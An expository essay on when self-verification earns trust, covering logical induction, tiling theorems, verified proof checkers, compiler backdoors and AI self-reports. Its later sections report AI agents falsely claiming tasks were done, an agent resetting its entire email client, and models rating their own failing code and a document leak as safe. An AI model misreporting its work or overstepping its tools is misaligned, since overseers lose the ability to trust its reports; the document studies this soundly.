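Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method of assigning probabilities that a computer can run, at least in principle. The older standard for rational probabilities is that no bookmaker should be able to offer a set of bets that the agent accepts and is bound to lose money on. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that this standard assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent. The assumption is unclear for mathematical questions, where one side may have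 calculated for longer. Logical induction requires only that no betting strategy a computer can run efficiently should be able to make unlimited profits from the agent's probabilities while risking a limited loss.

A logical inductor learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, if it supposes that further calculation will put its probability for a sentence above 0.99, it already gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.99 under that supposition. The approximation improves as the inductor runs, but the theorem does not guarantee any particular accuracy by a particular day.

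An inductor's self-trust can be enough for the agent to delegate in the register game. Suppose the agent lets its later self write a pair of numbers only if the later self assigns a probability above 0.99 to their being right. If the inductor's self-trust is accurate enough, the agent can expect at least about 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.80 dollars whenever its later self writes, and zero otherwise. The agent doesn't need the soundness schema, and it doesn't need to predict which numbers its later self will choose.

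Some badly built agents would fail this kind of check. Suppose a process assigns a sentence probability 0.9 on odd days and 0.1 on even days. On an odd day, it can foresee that it will assign 0.1 tomorrow. If it trusted that probability, it would adopt it today. A trader who bought at 0.1 and sold at 0.9 would make 0.8 every two days, so this process is not a logical inductor.

But the check does not detect a false axiom. An inductor that learns from the theorems of U becomes nearly certain that PA is inconsistent, and it trusts its later self as much as an inductor that learns from PA does. Its present and later selves would both accept the earlier deal, with PA in place of ZF, and pay for a search that never ends.

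### A tiling theorem for any goal

*Seeking Collaborators* reports a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Abram Demski, who wrote it, writes in the comments that he lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities can be strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, sketches such results. An agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if, given the chance, it would not want to modify that agent. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

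One of the paper's examples shows why this helps. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. Most agents would keep their 10 dollars after seeing heads, so before the toss they would want to rewrite themselves to pay. A UDT agent pays without needing to be rewritten.

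In the paper, a policy assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, and some of these actions modify the agent. Each policy also has an effective version, which looks the same to an outside observer but involves no self-modification. For example, if a policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective version has the robot pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have. The theorem depends on Policy Fairness, the assumption that the agent expects the same utility from any two policies with the same effective version. Without some such assumption, the environment could reward agents just for rewriting themselves.

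The version of UDT in the first theorem chooses, all at once, the policy with the highest expected utility. The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any policy M that involves self-modification, and let E be its effective version.
2. E modifies nothing, so it is its own effective version. M and E therefore have the same effective version.
3. By Policy Fairness, the agent expects the same utility from M and E. So it does not strictly prefer M to every policy without self-modification.

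The theorem holds whatever the agent values or initially believes, as long as its utility function and prior together satisfy Policy Fairness. Suppose a controller gets utility 1 if the tank bursts and 0 otherwise. Opening the valve and rewriting its own code to open the valve lead to the same behaviour, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. The same is true of a controller that gets utility 1 for keeping the tank intact.

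False beliefs are equally stable. Suppose an agent in the register game starts with a probability of 0.99 that 0 and 0 are the right numbers, but they are wrong. It expects 9.80 dollars from writing them, loses 1,000 dollars, and never sees a reason to change itself. Even the fairness assumption is about what the agent expects. An agent can satisfy it in an environment that is unfair in exactly the way the assumption is meant to exclude, for example if its engineers switch off any machine that edits its own code and the agent doesn't know about this rule.

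The theorem also allows an agent to choose M when it expects the same utility from M and E. Engineers who want the agent to leave its code alone would have to add a rule for breaking such ties.

### Agents that choose one action at a time

Demski and colleagues call their first theorem "not very satisfying" because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They therefore turn to Dai's earlier version of updateless decision theory, which chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent twice chooses between a green and a red button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It earns 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has a 0.8 probability of being red, then red has an expected value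 of 4 dollars and green only 2, so it chooses red, although it would do better to bind itself to green.

The second theorem excludes such cases by also assuming Policy Coordination, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent rates each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it would take itself. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's own policy is such a policy. This version contains no self-modification, so at every point the agent has an alternative it rates at least as highly as modifying itself. Demski and colleagues criticize their own result on the grounds that the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

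The paper's third theorem lets the agent reason about a later choice without knowing what it will be. It allows only self-modifications that change a single response, and requires what the paper calls Faith in Joint Argmax, which means the agent must expect at least as much from "whatever I judge best later" as from the best particular action it could name now. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

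The requirement sets a minimum on what the agent expects from its later choice, but no maximum. If the agent thinks the best later action is worth 10 dollars, it meets the requirement by expecting 10 or 50 dollars from its later choice, but not by expecting 9. Overconfidence therefore makes the requirement for self-trust easier to meet, and a cautious agent may fail it.

### Learning to trust oneself on average

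A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace this requirement with learning. If the agent underrates its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then no self-modification looks more than ε better to it than staying as it is. The manuscript argues that, under further conditions, the agent's average preference for modifying itself shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. One way to meet these conditions is to commit the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often.

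This condition does exclude some badly built agents, because an agent's estimates must come to match the rewards it receives. An agent that kept losing 1,000 dollars by writing 0 and 0 would have to revise its estimates. But an agent rewarded for bursting tanks could still meet the condition, since it would learn accurately what bursts them.

An average is also a weak guarantee against an act that an agent might need to perform only once. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to rewrite itself, by one unit of utility, on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The first 10,000 days include 100 such days, so its average preference over that period is 0.01. The average keeps falling towards zero, even though the preference never stops recurring. The commitment to exploration also means that if one of the ordinary actions bursts the tank, the agent has to keep trying it.

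In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Demski describes another revision. The 2025 paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. In a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, the agent instead assigns every action some chance of disrupting its calculations. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

### Stable and safe

Stability under self-examination is worth having. Suppose a controller is safe when engineers install it, but has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of dropping its pressure limit each time it rewrites itself. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the limit is still in place is about 37 per cent. This danger would disappear if the controller never had a reason to drop the limit. If it does have a reason, *Seeking Collaborators* argues, the controller and its builders are in effect working against each other.

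But the limit has to be safe to begin with. Suppose the engineers set it at 12 bar when the tank can only take 10. The controller is then stable at 12 bar, and if its utility function rewards running at any pressure up to 12, it will rate a correction to 10 as a loss. Demski and colleagues treat an AI system's willingness to let people change it as a separate application of tiling, in which the system has to trust humans rather than itself. They also distinguish the first task of making a system safe, which they call "already difficult", from the second task of keeping it from removing its safeguards.

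A stable arrangement can be bad for the agent in it. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes an agent whose successive selves keep punishing one another in a stable pattern. The two buttons are a simpler case. If each self expects the other to choose red, each does better by choosing red too, so the agent earns 5 dollars when it could have earned 10.

Learning that a controller would not change itself should not, by itself, make an engineer more confident that it is safe. She also needs reason to think that safe designs are more likely than unsafe ones to leave themselves unchanged. The tiling theorems provide no such reason, because their conditions do not distinguish safe goals from unsafe ones.

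Demski's recent work is about trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. The research question is when one should trust the other.

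## Whether certification from outside does better

An engineer learns nothing about a controller's safety from its self-approval if an unsafe controller would approve itself too. She learns more from a test that unsafe controllers usually fail, as long as she has a separate reason to trust the test.

Suppose she thinks a controller has a 0.9 probability of being safe, and an independent laboratory runs a test that 95 per cent of safe controllers and 10 per cent of unsafe ones pass. Of 1,000 such controllers, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 10 of the 100 unsafe ones would pass, so a pass, with a likelihood ratio of 9.5, raises her probability to about 0.99. The other 45 safe controllers and 90 unsafe ones would fail, so a failure would lower her probability to one third.

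The strength of this evidence depends largely on the 10 per cent pass rate for unsafe controllers. If the manufacturer chose the test cases, unsafe controllers might pass as often as safe ones, and a pass would then be no evidence of safety. The laboratory can estimate the rate by testing controllers that engineers already know to be unsafe. Every inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, so the corresponding rate for such proofs is always 100 per cent.

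### Proving PA consistent in another theory

A proof in a different theory is not necessarily a proof from outside. ZFC proves Con(PA), but it can also derive everything that PA can. If PA were inconsistent, ZFC would be too, and it would still prove Con(PA). Because the proof exists whether or not PA is consistent, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives someone who doubts PA no evidence either way.

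Now take a theory S that does not contain PA but can check calculations. A reader gives S a probability of 0.95 of being consistent and PA a probability of 0.9, and treats the two as independent:

| | PA consistent | PA inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| S consistent | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| S inconsistent | 0.045 | 0.005 |

If Con(PA) were false, a calculation could refute it, so a consistent S proves Con(PA) only if it is true. If she learns that S proves Con(PA), she can therefore rule out the case where S is consistent and PA is not, which had probability 0.095. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.905, and those where PA is consistent have 0.9, so her probability that PA is consistent rises to 0.9/0.905, or about 0.994. This assumes that S was certain to prove Con(PA) if both theories were consistent. With ZFC in place of S, the case had probability 0 from the start, so the proof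 rules out nothing.

### Gentzen's proof

In 1936 the logician Gerhard Gentzen published a consistency proof for PA that uses a theory of this second kind. The theory adds one principle to primitive recursive arithmetic, the usual standard for finitary proof.

The principle is about an ordering that continues past the whole numbers. ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Then come ω × 2, later ω² and ω^ω, and then ever taller towers of powers. Logicians call the first point beyond all these towers ε₀. The principle is that no sequence can descend forever from a point below ε₀. For example, a descending sequence that starts at ω must next go to some whole number n, and then at most n steps remain.

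The proof goes as follows:

1. Gentzen assigns each proof in PA a point below ε₀, which measures how complex the proof is.
2. A mechanical procedure turns any proof of 0 = 1 into another proof of 0 = 1 with a lower point. If the first proof uses induction to reach A(5), for instance, the procedure can start from A(0) and apply "if A(n), then A(n + 1)" five times instead. Induction counts as more complex than any finite chain of such steps.
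3. If PA had a proof of 0 = 1, repeating the procedure would give a sequence that descends forever.
4. No such sequence exists, so PA has no proof of 0 = 1.

PA can carry out the first three steps. It can also prove the principle for towers of any particular height, but not for all heights at once, and it has the same limitation with the hydra game. Gentzen's theory is weaker than PA in another respect, because it needs induction only for properties that a calculation can check, while PA allows induction for formulas with any number of "for all" and "there is".

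Opinions differ on whether this is reassuring. Tarski found the proof interesting, but said it had made the consistency of arithmetic more evident to him by no more than an epsilon. Others doubt PA because its induction axioms cover formulas about infinitely many numbers, and they find it easier to see that the descending sequences must end. Both reactions are reasonable because readers start with different beliefs. If someone gives PA a probability of 0.9, but gives 0.98 to the principle holding and the proof being correct, she should raise her probability for PA to at least 0.98. That minimum gives no reason for an increase to someone who already gave PA 0.9999. The proof also doesn't help a reader who believes the sequences must end only because she trusts induction in general.

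### Errors in proof checkers

People usually use a program to check long formal proofs, and both the program's logic and its code can contain errors. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives examples of both kinds of error from HOL, a family of checkers for higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and sets as well as individual objects.

Early versions of HOL let users define a constant by a formula containing a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type. Suppose a user defines c as "any two things of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type. Then c is true if α has only one member and false if α is the type of truth values. Since c is the same constant in both cases, this is a contradiction.

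Other versions had errors in the code for renaming variables. For example, a function might call its input x, ignore it, and return a different variable that is also called x. The two variables count as different only because they have different types. If a user then changes one type to match the other, they become the same variable, and the function returns its input unless the checker renames one of them. Harrison also reports that someone once announced that a prover had solved an open problem, but the solution depended on a bug.

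Later systems have had similar problems. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that the widely used prover Isabelle/HOL had accepted a circular pair of definitions. One defines a type T whose members are "true" and c. The other defines c as the claim that T has more than one member. If c is true, T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true. In 2020 the developers of MetaCoq, a project to verify the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq.

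Such bugs rarely lead anyone to a false result. In slides for a 2006 talk, Harrison sets out the "robust view" that even the flakiest provers are far more reliable than most human proofs, and that mistakes in describing the problem are more likely than mistakes in the prover.

### Proving HOL Light correct in HOL Light

HOL Light is a version of HOL in which only a kernel of about 400 lines of code can create theorems. Harrison used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. If HOL Light's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so he proved two closely related results instead.

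The logic starts with two types, truth values and individuals, and adds a type of functions from any type to any other. Its axiom of infinity is that there are infinitely many individuals. For the first result Harrison dropped this axiom, so one individual is enough. There are then 2 truth values, 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those to truth values, and so on. Every type is finite, so they all fit inside one infinite set. The full logic can supply such a set, so it proves that the logic without infinity is consistent.

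The second result keeps the axiom of infinity. There are then more sets of individuals than individuals, and still more sets of those sets. The full logic cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold all these levels, so Harrison added an axiom, I. It states that some set is larger than the set of whole numbers, and that any set smaller than it has fewer subsets than it has members. With I, the logic proves that the original logic is consistent. ZF proves that such a set exists, so anyone who accepts ZF can accept I.

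Neither result would persuade someone who doubts the logic itself, because the full logic would prove both if it were inconsistent. But Harrison was mainly worried about the code. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL had involved renaming variables, and those bugs led to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. So a proof that the renaming code is correct is useful even if it covers only the weaker logic.

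HOL Light might have accepted the proof only because of a bug. Harrison gives two answers. First, it would be a strange coincidence if a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere affected this particular proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code. The first answer is fair when the people writing a proof aren't trying to exploit bugs. The second is stronger because it adds a check from outside.

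Harrison's proof did not cover the rules for introducing new definitions, which had caused trouble in early HOL. It also did not cover the programming language OCaml, which then allowed programs to change a string of text after creating it. In principle, someone could therefore change the name of a constant inside a theorem after the kernel had checked it.

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled the first gap in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They used another prover, HOL4, to show that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths and that the rules of definition introduce no contradiction. For the full logic, they assumed that a suitable universe of sets exists instead of adding an axiom. They also produced a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a precise mathematical description, and found several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL.

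Kumar and colleagues suggest that a verified prover might one day check the proof of its own correctness. They would then have high confidence in the prover, but they point out that it could still be unsound, because a flaw in it might make it miss an error in that proof.

*Candle* (2025) describes a complete prover of this kind, a clone of HOL Light. Its correctness theorem covers the machine code and guarantees that every fact the program exports is valid in higher-order logic. That proof also uses HOL4, so a user still has to trust HOL4, as well as the formal description of the processor and the processor itself.

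### Milawa, MetaCoq and Lean4Lean

Jared Davis designed the prover Milawa as a chain of checkers. The first checker, A, is simple. It checks a proof that the next checker, B, accepts only formulas that A could also prove. B then checks a similar proof about a third checker, C, and so on up to a full theorem prover. The whole chain requires about 13,000 theorems.

The Löbian obstacle does not block the chain, because A only has to prove that B accepts no formula that A cannot prove, not that A's own theorems are true. For the same reason, the chain adds nothing to a user's confidence in A, which would approve any B if its logic were inconsistent.

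The confidence in A has to come from elsewhere. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp, implements the logic correctly. They then combined these proofs with a verified system for running Lisp on an ordinary processor. In a longer paper with the same title, Davis and Myreen (2015) say that, as far as they knew, the result was the most comprehensive evidence of a prover's soundness to date. Because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL, the proof did not need the extra assumption about sets that Kumar and colleagues needed.

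The MetaCoq project verified a checker for Coq in Coq, but had to assume that every calculation in Coq's logic ends. That assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem Coq cannot prove the assumption unless Coq is inconsistent. The proof therefore shows that the checker follows Coq's rules, but users must still trust the rules. The first version also left out some features of Coq, such as its module system.

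Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for the proof assistant Lean, written in Lean. It can check mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. The proof that it is correct was unfinished when Carneiro presented it in 2024, but the checker was already useful because a separate program need not repeat an error in Lean's original C++ kernel. Anyone who accepts ZFC and infinitely many inaccessible cardinals also has a proof that Lean's logic is consistent.

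### A flaw that the source code does not show

Every prover runs as machine code, which a compiler usually produces from source code that people can read. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler can carry a flaw that appears nowhere in its source:

1. Someone changes the compiler so that it recognises the program that handles logins and adds a secret way in.
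2. They also make it recognise its own source code and add both changes to the new compiler it produces.
3. They compile this altered compiler, then restore the original, clean source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. Reading the source of the compiler or the login program does not reveal the tampering. Thompson built such a compiler and let some colleagues copy it. They never found the secret way in, though they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

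David Wheeler's answer, set out in a 2009 dissertation, is to bring in a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler K.

1. Use the second compiler to compile K's source. The result should behave as K's source describes, although its machine code will usually differ from K's.
2. Use that result to compile K's source again.
3. Compare the output with K, bit by bit.

If K is clean, both K and the program from the first step do what the source describes, so they should produce identical code from the same input. If K has Thompson's flaw, the output will lack it and the comparison will fail. The second compiler can have flaws of its own, as long as K's source doesn't trigger them. Suppose a user is 90 per cent sure that K is clean and thinks a flawed K would have a 1 per cent chance of passing the comparison. If a clean K always passes, a match raises her probability that K is clean to about 99.9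 per cent.

A match shows only that K corresponds to its source. In 2024 a software engineer discovered a back door in xz, a widely used compression library. Part of the back door was only in the release archives, which the project's co-maintainer had prepared. Anyone who rebuilt the library faithfully from those archives would have rebuilt the back door too.

### Who checks the checker

The obvious objection to outside certification is that the certifier needs certifying too. A proof in HOL4 certifies Candle, but something else has to certify HOL4. If every certifier needs another, the chain goes on forever, returns to where it started, or ends with a certifier that nobody has checked.

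This is true, and longer chains are also more likely to fail. If a conclusion depends on five certifiers in a row, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being right, the probability that they are all right is only about 0.95. But certifiers can also examine the same thing separately, and then a false result gets through only if they all miss it. Suppose a second laboratory tests the controllers with the same success rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. Of the 100 unsafe controllers, 10 pass the first test and only 1 passes both. A controller that passes both is safe with a probability of about 0.999.

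The gain depends on the errors being independent. If 5 of the 100 unsafe controllers have a fault that neither laboratory can detect, about 5 will pass both tests, and the probability falls to about 0.994. More tests of the same kind won't catch those five. Similarly, two provers that use the same logic can both miss a flaw in it, and comparing two compilers descended from the same altered compiler can fail to reveal the alteration.

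The starting point can also be very small. GNU Guix, a software distribution, builds more than 22,000 packages from an initial program of 357 bytes. Several people can independently read 357 bytes, or the 400 lines of HOL Light's kernel. This replaces one large thing to trust with a few small ones that are unlikely to fail together, although a determined sceptic can continue the regress by doubting the readers or the processor.

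### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

Some recent papers argue that any form of certification has mathematical limits. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

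Suppose the system, A, has to say whether a given program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which takes as input a program P and a record R of a run of A:

1. If R is not a correct record of A concluding that P always stops, G stops.
2. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, R) and then gives a different output from P's.

If A is accurate, P does stop in the second case, so G always stops. But A cannot certify that G always stops. If it did, there would be a record R of the run in which it did so, and G with the input (G, R) would have to run itself on the same input and return a different output. G would never finish, so A would have been wrong. An accurate A therefore cannot give a verdict on G, although anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G always stops.

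They also prove a version with a time limit. A program runs A to find out whether the program itself will still be running after a certain number of steps, and stops if A answers yes. An accurate A needs nearly that many steps to answer, but people who trust A can see immediately that the program will not stop in time. Another version covers systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers and are right to within 0.25.

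The proofs are correct, but the people in them show that G always stops by using the premise that A is accurate, an advantage that has nothing to do with human reasoning. A second program with that premise could give the same proof, which fails if A is not accurate. A cannot use the premise about itself for much the same reason that a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness schema. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the older claim that Gödel's theorem makes human minds superior to machines.

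They also acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem shows that such a system must abstain on certain programs that refer to it, which seems a minor limitation for a pressure controller. The theorem still allows people to have good outside evidence that a system is accurate.

### Safety for all programs and safety for one

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint, makes a broader claim. It argues that no method of verifying advanced AI can have all of these properties:

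- It is sound, so it never certifies an unsafe system.
- It is complete, so it certifies every safe one.
- It is tractable, so it finishes in a reasonable time.

The argument relies on established theorems. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Limiting the question to finite machines does not help if the answer must cover finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check one fixed finite system by going through every state, though this may take far too long.

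One reply, which critics also made to the tiling paper, is that designers can choose programs that are easy to verify. For example, if each loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds, a checker can confirm from the code that the program stops. In a 2025 paper that Gumbau Mezquita discusses, Melo and colleagues propose building AI only from machines guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita answers that this gives up generality, and that a self-modifying system may turn into something outside the class its designers verified. These are real drawbacks, but a verifier that rejects some safe programs can still be sound and fast, and anyone who can redesign a rejected program may not mind the rejections.

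Gumbau Mezquita also considers tests of a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A system that behaves well on inputs 0 to t and badly on input t + 1 can extend its good behaviour each time the testers extend their set, so it passes every test without ever being safe. This is a fair warning about tests that the system can predict, but it does not apply to a proof about the system's code, which can cover infinitely many inputs in a finite number of lines.

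In the part about self-modification, Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe after its next change. The preprint's example does not support this. In it, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the change removes every output except the one for input 0. No algorithm can decide in general whether this change leaves a system's status as it was, because no algorithm can decide whether the original system was safe. But if the original is known to be safe, the change always makes it unsafe. Other changes do raise the difficulty Gumbau Mezquita describes, such as one after which the system keeps working only as long as some unrelated program keeps running, but engineers can refuse to allow such changes.

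The claim that supervision leads to an endless regress has a similar problem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it supervises, and assumes that it also modifies itself. A proof checker meets neither condition. HOL Light's kernel is tiny and does not rewrite itself, yet it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than it is, because the hard work of finding a proof is left to whoever wants the certificate.

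### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes using this division of labour for systems that modify themselves. A person, a search program or a language model proposes a change, with evidence that it meets a stated policy. A gate, ideally small and mechanical, checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change, so nobody has to trust the proposer.

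Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rule for applying functions can be changed while it runs. Under the policy, a change may add new behaviour but must preserve what already worked, and a proof of this must pass Lean's kernel. The expression (2 3 4) applies the number 2 as if it were a function. The gate admits a change that makes this mean multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then give 6 and no valid proof could show that the old behaviour survives.

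The gate is incomplete by design, so it will reject a harmless change if the proposer cannot find a proof. Like the proof about the faster sorting routine, it largely avoids the Löbian obstacle, because no proposer has to show that everything Lean proves is true. But a policy of preserving old behaviour would also preserve its mistakes, such as a pressure limit that engineers had set too high.

Amin also allows the gate's policy to change, subject to a second gate one level up, whose policy can change in turn. Any actual system has a top policy that no further gate protects, and designers have to examine that policy themselves. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can never work together.

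Bugs in the checker matter more as the proposer becomes more capable. Harrison could reasonably assume that his proof had not hit an unknown bug in HOL Light. A language model that tries thousands of proofs until one passes might find such a bug by accident, and the checker would then accept a false proof. Running each proof through a second, separately written checker would help, because the same false proof would have to get past both.

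## What AI systems' reports about themselves are worth

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, such as answers to questions or computer code. Developers often ask a model whether code it wrote is correct, whether an action it plans is safe, or whether it has finished a task. The answers resemble self-proofs, but the argument from explosion doesn't directly apply to them. A language model doesn't derive its answers from a fixed list of axioms, so it can output that a valve is open to one user and that it is shut to another without also outputting that 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply either, so a model's report that it is safe is not in itself a sign that it is unsafe.

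The condition on evidence also applies to AI systems' reports about themselves. A model's statement that it is safe should raise a reader's confidence only to the extent that an unsafe model would be less likely to make the same statement. If developers have trained a model to sound reassuring about safety, it will do so whether or not it is safe, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. Explosion keeps the ratio at or below 1 for a theory's proof of its own consistency, but there is no such limit for a model's statements. Their ratio depends on the model and the question, and researchers can sometimes measure it.

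### When checking one's own steps helps

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied very small models that multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Each model proposes a step, marks it right or wrong, and tries again if it marked the step wrong. It can err by accepting a wrong step or rejecting a right one. For a simplified kind of reasoning with unlimited attempts, they proved that self-checking improves the final answers exactly when the rates of these two errors add up to less than 1.

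For a single step, let μ be the probability that the proposed step is right, a the rate at which the model accepts wrong steps, and r the rate at which it rejects right ones.

1. The model proposes a right step and accepts it with probability μ(1 − r).
2. It proposes a wrong step and accepts it with probability (1 − μ)a.
3. The odds that an accepted step is right are therefore μ/(1 − μ) multiplied by (1 − r)/a.

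The factor (1 − r)/a is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, and it is above 1 exactly when a + r is below 1. So the theorem applies the ordinary condition on evidence, a likelihood ratio above 1, to each step of the reasoning.

Suppose a model needs five steps to solve a problem, one wrong step ruins the answer, and each step it proposes is right with probability 0.8. Without self-checking, the model solves about 33 per cent of such problems. If it accepts 90 per cent of right steps and 30 per cent of wrong ones, it is three times as likely to accept a right step as a wrong one. Each accepted step is then right with probability 0.92, and the model solves about 67 per cent of the problems. If it also accepts 90 per cent of wrong steps, checking makes no difference, and if it accepts more than that, checking lowers the success rate.

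Yu and colleagues trained models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On the harder problems of the kind used in training, self-checking generally helped the two larger sizes but did not reliably help the smallest. To find the error rates, they used a separate checker that is always right, which is easy to build for multiplication and Sudoku. The model could not have supplied the rates itself, because it would have had to recognise wrong steps that it had already accepted as correct.

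Further training also changed the rates. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the models for correct final answers, the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones, a shift they call an "optimistic bias". They argue that rejecting right steps uses up a limited number of attempts, so training favours leniency. Error rates measured before a round of training may therefore be wrong after it. Yu and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to large language models.

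### Models that review their own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and standard tests established which fixes worked. The study scored the ratings by the probability that a randomly chosen working fix was rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing would score 0.5.

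The model scored 0.99 when it rated the fix in a new conversation, where the fix appeared as code from an unspecified source. It scored 0.89 when it rated the fix in the same response where it wrote it, and 0.92 when the user asked for the rating in a later message. The scores dropped mostly because the model gave higher ratings to fixes that failed. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Giving the models more room to reason before answering did not consistently help.

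A model's review of code depended on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. A simple remedy is therefore to copy the work into a new conversation and request the review there, though this takes more computing.

The bias is easy to miss in testing. When models reviewed code by a different model, the score stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the code as their own. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own code.

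Suppose 800 of an agent's 1,000 fixes are good, and a developer has found that the reviewing model approves 95 per cent of good fixes and 10 per cent of bad ones. She expects it to approve 760 good fixes and 20 bad ones, so 1 approved fix in 39 will be bad. In one of Khullar and colleagues' settings, where text planted in the code had led the model to write something insecure, self-review made approval five times more likely. If the same factor applied here, the model would approve 100 bad fixes, about 1 in 9 of its approvals. The developer's estimate would be too low because she did not measure the error rates under self-review. Khullar and colleagues caution that their tasks were simple and that they did not study long, realistic assignments.

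### Work reported as done

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send email, change files and run programs. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make such agents fail. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each had its own storage and a chat channel.

In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. In another case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later pressed it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its whole email client and reported that the reset was complete. The reset left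 Ash without access to its mail, and Ash had not properly verified that the secret was gone.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. The participants were looking for failures, and the set-up did not follow the security recommendations for the agent software. One false report is enough to show that "done" does not guarantee a finished task. To judge how far to trust "done", a user also needs to know how often agents say it when they have finished the task and how often they say it when they have not.

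### The same report with and without measured rates

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks and has people check every result:

| | Task finished | Task not finished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "done" | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| Agent reports "not done" | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The agent reports "done" for 95 per cent of finished tasks and 40 per cent of unfinished ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.4. When it reports "done" for a new task of the same kind, the probability that the task is finished rises from 0.80 to about 0.90.

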